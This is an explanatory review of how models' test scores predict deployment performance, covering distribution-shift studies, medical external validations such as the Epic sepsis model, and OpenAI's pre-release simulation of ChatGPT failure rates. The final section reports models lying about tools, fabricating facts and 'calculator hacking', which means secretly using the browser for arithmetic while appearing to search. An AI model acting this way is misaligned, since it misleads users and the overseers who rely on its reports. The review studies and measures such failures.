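The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy to z, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where an extra point of accuracy is harder to gain.

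On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved it along the line relating the two accuracies, but not off it. The lines differed from the one that equal accuracy on both tests would produce, because models lost a predictable amount of accuracy under the new distribution. Bounds based on the distance between P and Q cannot predict this loss, because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be.

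### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the inputs in each form a bell curve with the same width σ in every direction. A linear classifier draws a straight boundary between the classes. If the centre of each class is a distance m from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy has a z value of m/σ.

Now suppose the shift multiplies the positions of the centres by α and the width by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to parallel with the boundary, so the push hardly changes the distance to it. That distance becomes about αm, the width becomes γσ, and therefore:

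z on Q ≈ (α/γ) × z on P

The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, so their ranking does not change. If the factor is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on P will have about 87.5% on Q, and one with 90% will have about 81.5%.

The argument holds only if the direction in which the shift moves inputs is unrelated to the model. An attacker who has studied the model can choose a direction that moves inputs across its decision boundary. A shift that reverses a shortcut also breaks the assumption, because it changes a feature the models have learned to use.

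R² also depends on how the noise is spread across directions. Noise that was equally strong in every direction gave the R² of 0.44 in the table. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory had suggested.

An evaluator can look for a linear relationship between models' test and deployment accuracies without any deployment labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when this relationship holds, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree also follow a line, with a similar slope. The evaluator can measure these rates on unlabelled deployment inputs and use them to estimate deployment accuracy. Like other agreement-based methods, this could fail if the networks rely on the same shortcut and make the same mistakes.

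### Where the line disappears or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship on Camelyon17 between accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Training on altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

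Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at this dataset in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, stopping after one to ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers that did slightly better on familiar hospitals did worse at the new one.

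Classifiers trained with a method that pushes them to rely on different features covered a wider range of scores and showed the pattern more clearly. Their accuracy at the new hospital rose with test accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the downward trend vanished, leaving models with nearly the same test accuracy but very different results at the new hospital. Some other studies had kept only models with near-maximal test scores, so they could not have observed a trade-off.

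They explain that some features improve predictions on P but worsen them on Q, and they prove that this can happen even in linear regression. For example, suppose one input equals the target plus noise with a variance of 1, both in the test and in deployment. A second input equals the target plus independent noise with a variance of 1 in the test and 9 in deployment. Using only the first input gives a mean squared error of 1 in both settings. Averaging the two inputs reduces the error to (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 in the test but raises it to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5 in deployment.

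Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common these are. On Camelyon17, the classifiers from ordinary training differed very little in test accuracy, and the wider range of accuracies came from a method designed to produce unusual models. The study is therefore good evidence against using test scores to choose between near-equal models, but weaker evidence that ordinary models with very different scores will reverse their ranking under a new distribution.

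### Wrong labels in the training data

In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues reversed the relationship between test accuracy and accuracy under a new distribution across a more varied set of over 400 models. They trained the models on satellite images from FMoW, where Miller and colleagues had found a nearly perfect linear relationship. They selected training images so that the region predicted the label, which created a shortcut, and corrupted each label with 50% probability.

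Among the models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher test accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test. Without the wrong labels, the two accuracies were positively correlated. The correlation was also positive, though weaker, when the researchers kept models from memorising all the wrong labels, for example by stopping training early. In a similar experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation was positive with few wrong labels and negative with many.

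To memorise wrong labels, a model has to use irrelevant features that happen to distinguish individual training cases. Each feature has little effect on new cases from P, but a shift can push many of them in the same harmful direction. In an invented example, the correct answer leads by 1 unit before the shift, and each irrelevant feature the model uses reduces that lead by 0.01 after it. A model that uses 50 such features still answers correctly, with a lead of 0.5, but one that uses 500 gets the answer wrong.

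More training data can lower a model's accuracy on shifted data, because if a fixed percentage of labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets raised test accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

A 50% corruption rate is extreme, and the researchers deliberately added both the shortcut and the wrong labels. They found evidence that, without the shortcut, wrong labels would not have reversed the relationship on these datasets. But the experiment shows that a linear relationship that is reliable for models trained on one kind of data may not hold for models trained on a different selection of the same images.

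### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Researchers have designed many training methods to make models rely less on shortcuts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, did as well as the best of these methods across seven datasets. That could mean that shortcuts rarely matter in practice, or that the datasets don't include the shifts that make shortcuts harmful.

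Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. They derive conditions under which a shifted test can reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. Under those conditions, accuracy on the original test should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted test. Most leading benchmarks have such a correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for judging whether a method has removed harmful shortcuts. They recommend looking for events that change real data in a suitable way, such as a pandemic.

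This criticism applies to what researchers infer from the benchmarks. FMoW may be a poor test of methods against shortcuts, but it contains later images from real satellites, so anyone classifying such images can learn from its line. It would be a mistake to expect the same line under a shift that reverses a shortcut.

A benchmark's average can also hide shifts that reverse the ranking of models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of cases on which models with higher accuracy on the original test data did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted cases.

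The model with the higher test score can still have the higher average accuracy on shifted data, even if it does worse on most of the cases. Suppose it is 10 points less accurate than its rival on 55% of the shifted cases and 30 points more accurate on the other 45%. Its overall accuracy is then 0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 10 = 8 points higher. If the cases on which it does worse make up more than 75% of deployment, the rival is more accurate overall.

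A search through thousands of cases will probably find some that show an inverse pattern by chance, so it matters whether the selected cases have something in common. The paper reports that they form meaningful groups, but an evaluator would still need to know whether new deployment cases belong to one of them.

### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

The results of Miller and colleagues and of D'Amour and colleagues are compatible, because a correlation depends both on how widely the models' test scores vary and on how closely accuracy under the new distribution follows those scores.

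Suppose a shift lowers models' accuracy by 10 points on average, and the size of the drop has a standard deviation of 2 points across models. If the models' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between test accuracy and shifted accuracy is 10/√(10² + 2²) ≈ 0.98. The same shift gives a correlation of 0.1/√(0.1² + 2²) ≈ 0.05 if the test scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, as with the 50 image classifiers.

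If the deviations follow a bell curve, we can also calculate how often the model with the higher test score remains the better one:

| Gap in test accuracy | Chance that the higher-scoring model is still better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 51% |
| 1 point | 64% |
| 3 points | 86% |
| 10 points | More than 99.9% |

These figures assume that the gaps in test accuracy are real. A small test set adds chance error, which makes narrow gaps even less informative. The typical deviation also varies between shifts, and was evidently much larger than 2 points on Camelyon17, where models with the same test score differed by up to 45 points on the new distribution.

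A developer can therefore use test scores to choose a shortlist, then compare those models on stress tests or labelled deployment cases. How many models to keep depends on the risk that they rely on shortcuts. In the simulated data with colours, discarding every model more than 10 points below the top score would have eliminated the only one that worked after the shift.

Comparing two models can take fewer labels than measuring how accurate each one is. Suppose two models answer yes/no questions in deployment. On 12% of cases only model A is right, and on 8% only model B is, so A is 4 percentage points more accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs to run both models on about 970 cases. But only the 20% of cases on which they disagree, about 195, need labels, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong.

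### Language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on an ordinary test.

In the training data for this task, sentences that share many words tend to follow from each other, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. On a stress test where this shortcut fails, the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their ordinary test accuracy was only 0.07. On sentences with spelling errors it was about 0.4, so ordinary scores were somewhat informative there. Results depended on the random seed used in pretraining as well as the one used in fine-tuning, so a developer who builds on someone else's model can inherit its weaknesses.

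Larger shifts may also have reversed rankings on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Teney and colleagues re-examined another team's results and found that, on three benchmarks for this task, models with higher test scores tended to do worse under the new distribution. The other team's results on question answering, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive correlation.

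There is less evidence about rankings for recent models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, using questions built around misleading associations, and the best model scored only 37.9%. Large models trained on broad data could therefore still fall for shortcuts in 2025, but the result doesn't show whether models with higher scores on ordinary tests avoided them better. The effect of the random seed is also hard to measure, because training a large language model dozens of times would be extremely expensive.

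Even the distinction between ordinary and shifted tests becomes unclear when models train on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that computer-vision researchers once designed shifted tests with image styles that did not occur in the training data. Web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may already include those in the test. If a model has trained on sketches, a sketch test no longer measures how well it handles an unfamiliar style. Models could therefore rank in the same order on several public tests because their training data covered all of them, yet rank differently on a hospital's private records.

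## Deployed systems compared with their test scores

The experiments with rebuilt test sets and retrained models took place in laboratories. Evidence from medicine is closer to actual use, because hospitals record what later happened to the patients whose risk a model predicted. Researchers call it "external validation" when they test a finished model on data from a site, period or population not used to train it.

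### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a patient network at Indiana University. No hospital was using their neural networks to treat patients, but a buyer would care about the test at a new hospital. The measure is again the AUC, the chance that a model scores a sick patient above a healthy one.

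| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Other NIH patients | 0.750 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.695 |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | Other Mount Sinai patients | 0.802 |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.717 |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.756 |
| Both | Other patients from both | 0.931 |
| Both | Indiana | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons with a new hospital, the AUC fell by more than chance could easily explain. In the other two, a model trained at one hospital was tested on images from Indiana. These two are weak evidence that performance held, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and a real drop could have gone unnoticed.

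The model trained on both hospitals had the best test score and the largest drop. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image reaches an AUC of 0.861. A neural network can easily follow such a rule, since a separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of these images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient.

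The pooled model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai data alone and 0.733 on NIH data alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its results at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Its AUC on the two hospitals' combined data was high, at 0.931, because many of the comparisons were between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other, which don't arise within a single hospital.

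Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays as taken either on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

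### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

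Epic and the Michigan team counted different things as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A model that recognises sepsis only once doctors are treating it can do well on Epic's test but be of little help on a ward. Singh objected that Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

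*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations elsewhere with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model gave warning of 14.7% of the sepsis cases they counted for the six-hour window that Epic recommends. Among all patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

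Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, just after each had begun using it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
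|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Performance held in this case, whereas the original version reached only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But all four systems had first adjusted the new model to local data, so the result supports using the model with that adjustment. The study doesn't show how the model would have performed without it.

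The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. In Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a model's measured performance can depend on the definition of sepsis alone. They ran the second version of the model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians, then evaluated the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition used for public-health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. Under the research definition, the AUC was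 0.75 when they kept only the predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

The mix of patients also affects the AUC. About two thirds of the visits in this study were to emergency departments and ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC for patients admitted from the emergency department was 0.75, well below the overall 0.89. Patient mix may partly explain why the four health systems differed. The two with the highest AUCs also had the shortest typical visits, about five hours.

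### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

When a hospital uses a model, it sets a threshold, and the model raises an alert when a patient's score passes it. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, as Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. Any change that preserves the order, such as halving every score, leaves the AUC unchanged, but a threshold chosen beforehand may now be in the wrong place.

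In an invented example, the scores of sick and healthy patients at two hospitals follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. The second hospital's laboratory equipment makes every score 15 points lower, and both hospitals raise an alert at 30:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, sick patients | 40 | 25 |
| Average score, healthy patients | 20 | 5 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
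| Sick patients who trigger an alert | 84% | 31% |
| Healthy patients who trigger an alert | 16% | 0.6% |

A threshold of 15 would restore the original performance at the second hospital, but someone has to notice that the threshold needs changing, and the AUC does not show this.

Roberts and colleagues also rely on a constructed example, but the sepsis results suggest that the problem occurs in practice. The threshold that identified 60% of sepsis patients was a score of 37 at Emory and 14 in Michigan. Using Emory's threshold in Michigan would have identified fewer than 60% of them, and using Michigan's at Emory would have caused more false alarms. Adjusting the model to local patients did not make the thresholds agree.

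Uncertainty thresholds can also fail on new data. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system that holds back images when its predictions are too uncertain. Its developers set the cut-off so that about 50% of images would pass. On 614 images from an outside collection, only 20.5% did, so the system held back more images than intended and specialists would have to read many more than planned. The system advised against a biopsy for six patients' images and was right each time, but six cases are far too few to establish an error rate.

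In some settings, a model only needs to rank cases. A clinic that can examine exactly 20 patients a day can take the 20 with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that measures based on order became popular partly in information retrieval, where the number of results on a page is also fixed. But a doctor who weighs the risk of an operation against the risk of waiting needs probabilities that match how often the disease occurs. To check those probabilities or set an alert threshold, a hospital has to label some of its own cases before it turns the alerts on.

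### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and photographs of the eye show the damage early. Google developed a model to read such photographs and tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of which were clear enough to grade.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep learning system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the share of images rejected for poor quality in Thai screening ranged from 8% to 39%, and mentions poor lighting, slow connections and disrupted routines among the difficulties.

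Suppose the model correctly reads about 95% of the images it accepts, with one image per patient. At a clinic where it rejects 8% of images, 87% of patients get a correct reading, but at one where it rejects 39%, only 58% do. A test set of clear images cannot show this difference, because accuracy on accepted images is 95% at both clinics. Patients without a reading may have to travel to a specialist, which the screening was supposed to spare most of them.

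The photographer's training seems to affect how many photographs can be graded. In another eye-screening study, which The Hospitalist covered, 42.5% of photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer. The patients also differed, so training may not account for the whole gap.

The Thai system later did well in a larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its readings on the spot and was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study supports using the model under supervision. About 32% of patients received a referral, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. The difficulties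 in the clinics are compatible with the model's accuracy because they concerned getting readable images, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

### Google Flu Trends and change over time

A model can also fail without being deployed in a new place. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from web searches, and its estimates stopped matching the official figures.

The method worked only as long as the relationship between search volume and flu cases stayed the same. Suppose 2% of people with flu search for their symptoms when the model is fitted. If alarming news or a new search suggestion raises this to 3%, the estimate rises by half even though no more people are ill. Held-out weeks from the original period could not have revealed this change, which is called concept shift.

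The two suspected causes, changes to Google's search engine and changes in people's search habits, call for different precautions. Google could have checked the flu estimates whenever it altered the search engine, but it did not control when public anxiety changed. Regularly comparing the estimates with official counts would guard against both, provided that the new relationship lasted long enough to measure. In the example, a steady overestimate of 50% is easy to correct, but one that comes and goes with the news is much harder.

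Medical images can also change quickly. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients from a dataset that ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that ran until January 2022. The disease, its treatment and the people who caught it all changed over that time. However, the two datasets overlap by almost a year, so time may not explain the whole drop. The researchers also redivided the first dataset 200 times, because a single division can give an unusually high or low score by chance.

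### Testing a model and deploying a person with a model

In the cases so far, the model at least performed the same task in testing as in use. Chatbots that answer medical questions are different because a person has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the answer.

Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial of medical advice from language models with nearly 1,300 members of the British public, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search or their own judgment.

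The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* describes a study that used ten scenarios and three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Tested without human participants, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people using the same models identified relevant conditions in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, which was no better than the control group.

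The researchers found that participants often did not know what information the model needed. Slightly different questions could produce very different answers, and the answers often mixed good advice with bad, which participants struggled to tell apart.

Losses at successive steps can produce a gap this large even if no single step fails badly. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has the full facts, users supply enough of them 60% of the time, and users who receive the right suggestion pick it out 60% of the time. The combined success rate is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 34%. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would add less than two percentage points. Both 60% figures are invented, but the example shows why a medical exam, which tests only the first step, can be a poor guide to the combined rate.

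The three models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Measuring that would require tests with people, because an exam question already contains everything needed to answer it. The trial's own test data also differed from deployment data, because its participants were acting out a written scenario. People who are really ill know more about their symptoms but may also be frightened or confused.

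Results with trained clinicians have been less discouraging, because people who can judge a model's answers get more from it. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. But cardiologists who worked with AMIE usually noticed such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall than those of cardiologists who worked without it.

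Better assessments do not always lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After statistical adjustment the estimate slightly favoured the model, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the model was safe and that any benefit was probably modest. Failures were rare, which left little room for improvement.

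### How often performance holds

The second Epic model and the later Thai study show that a model can perform well in deployment after a good test score, but these examples don't show how often this happens. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) cites systematic reviews that found a median drop of 10% to 12% in the AUC of clinical prediction models on external data. This evidence is second-hand, and the median doesn't show how widely the drops varied.

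The diabetes model's AUC in the same paper fell from 0.794 to 0.717, a drop of 9.7%. Percentages like this make the loss look small because guessing already achieves an AUC of 0.5. The model lost about 26% of its advantage over guessing.

Published cases are also a biased sample. Failures are probably more likely to be published, because a widely used product that fails makes a more interesting paper than one that works as advertised. There may also be an opposite bias, since a company has little reason to publish when it finds that its model performs poorly at a customer's hospital. Nobody can tell from the published studies alone which bias is larger. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing models before anyone knows their external results, then reporting every result.

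### Several causes at once, and outcomes that depend on the model

Most external validations change several things at once. In the diabetes model's validation, the disease was less common, the inputs had a different distribution, and the labels came from self-reports instead of laboratory tests. The drop in AUC doesn't show how much each change contributed. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that the racial make-up of their Houston patients explains part of the poor result, but they did not report the model's accuracy by race, and their definition of sepsis also differed from the one Epic had used in development. The pneumonia researchers could isolate a cause because they retrained the model with one factor altered, which a hospital usually can't do with a commercial product.

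Once a model is in use, it can also change the outcomes that evaluators use to score it. Many definitions of sepsis require a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert may prompt exactly those orders. (A patient with untreated sepsis counts as healthy under such a definition, which is another form of the selective-labels problem.)

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would have met the definition of sepsis without any alert. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 more patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, those 50 also count as having sepsis, and the share of correct alerts rises from 10% to 15% even though the model predicts no better. Successful alerts can also lower the share. If they lead to early treatment that prevents organ failure in 40 of the original 100 patients, those 40 no longer meet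 the definition, and the share falls from 10% to 6%.

Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such changes in doctors' behaviour may have inflated the second Epic model's accuracy, but give two reasons to think the effect was small. The sepsis rate changed little after the hospitals introduced the new model, and they were replacing one alert with another without otherwise changing their routines. Neither reason is conclusive, because extra cases and prevented cases could cancel out, and the earlier rate came from a period when the first model's alerts were already influencing doctors.

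Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids this problem because nobody sees the scores and so nobody can react to them. But a silent test can't show whether doctors would act on the alerts or whether patients would benefit. It is also hard to arrange once a hospital depends on a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently, but the four health systems were already using the alerts to care for patients.

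## Forecasts of language-model failures checked after release

A developer can forecast a language model's failure rates before release by testing it under conditions that imitate deployment. It records the forecasts and compares them with the real rates after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for the models behind ChatGPT.

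### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
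4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for each known kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the researchers made forecasts for the other three models. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of harmful content or responses, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. All were rare, with actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

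The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which the team completed after release.

### Predicting whether failures become more or less common

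The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts produce far more failures than ordinary use does. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts but in about 0.06% of real replies. A developer can still use the prompts to predict whether failures will become more or less common, by checking whether the new model fails on more of them than the old one did.

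Challenging prompts existed for nine kinds of failure, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its summary without mentioning that it covers only the 13 larger changes.

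There were only 13 comparisons, and three of them were about extremist content. No model had failed on any of the challenging prompts for that category, so the forecast based on those prompts was no change, which counted as a miss each time. Without these three comparisons, forecasts from the simulation were right in 9 of 10 cases and forecasts from the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

### Predicting the rates themselves

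OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, calculated by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. For example, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 1.5 if the real rate is 15.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some very good ones and some very bad ones. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

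| Failure | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a forecast of no change between models can have a high correlation, because some failures are always much more common than others. From the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, we can calculate that assuming it would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87 with the real rates, compared with about 0.88 for the simulation. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

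The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies, the score is:

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower (better) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed. Common failures count for more under this scoring rule, and three categories largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot from its forecast for lying about tools, but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

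Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows which categories they will affect until after release. Grouping the categories this way also favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

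The researchers also converted the challenging-prompt results into forecast rates, using the relationship between prompt failures and real failures for earlier models. The simulation did better than these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories, and a one-sided test of the average score gave p = 0.047. But the researchers corrected an error in the converted rates after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating this result as confirmatory. The original forecasts from 6 March did not clearly beat either alternative.

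### A failure that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so the audit could have warned OpenAI in advance. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new kinds of misbehaviour, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new kind they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

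The audit found no new type of failure in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The team concludes that no new type occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that at most ten new types exist and that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times in the sample.

Finding a failure was easier than forecasting its rate. The forecast rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It suggested that the behaviour had almost disappeared, but the real rate was three times that of GPT-5.2.

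### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these errors, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own conversations. This gave them three rates for each failure:

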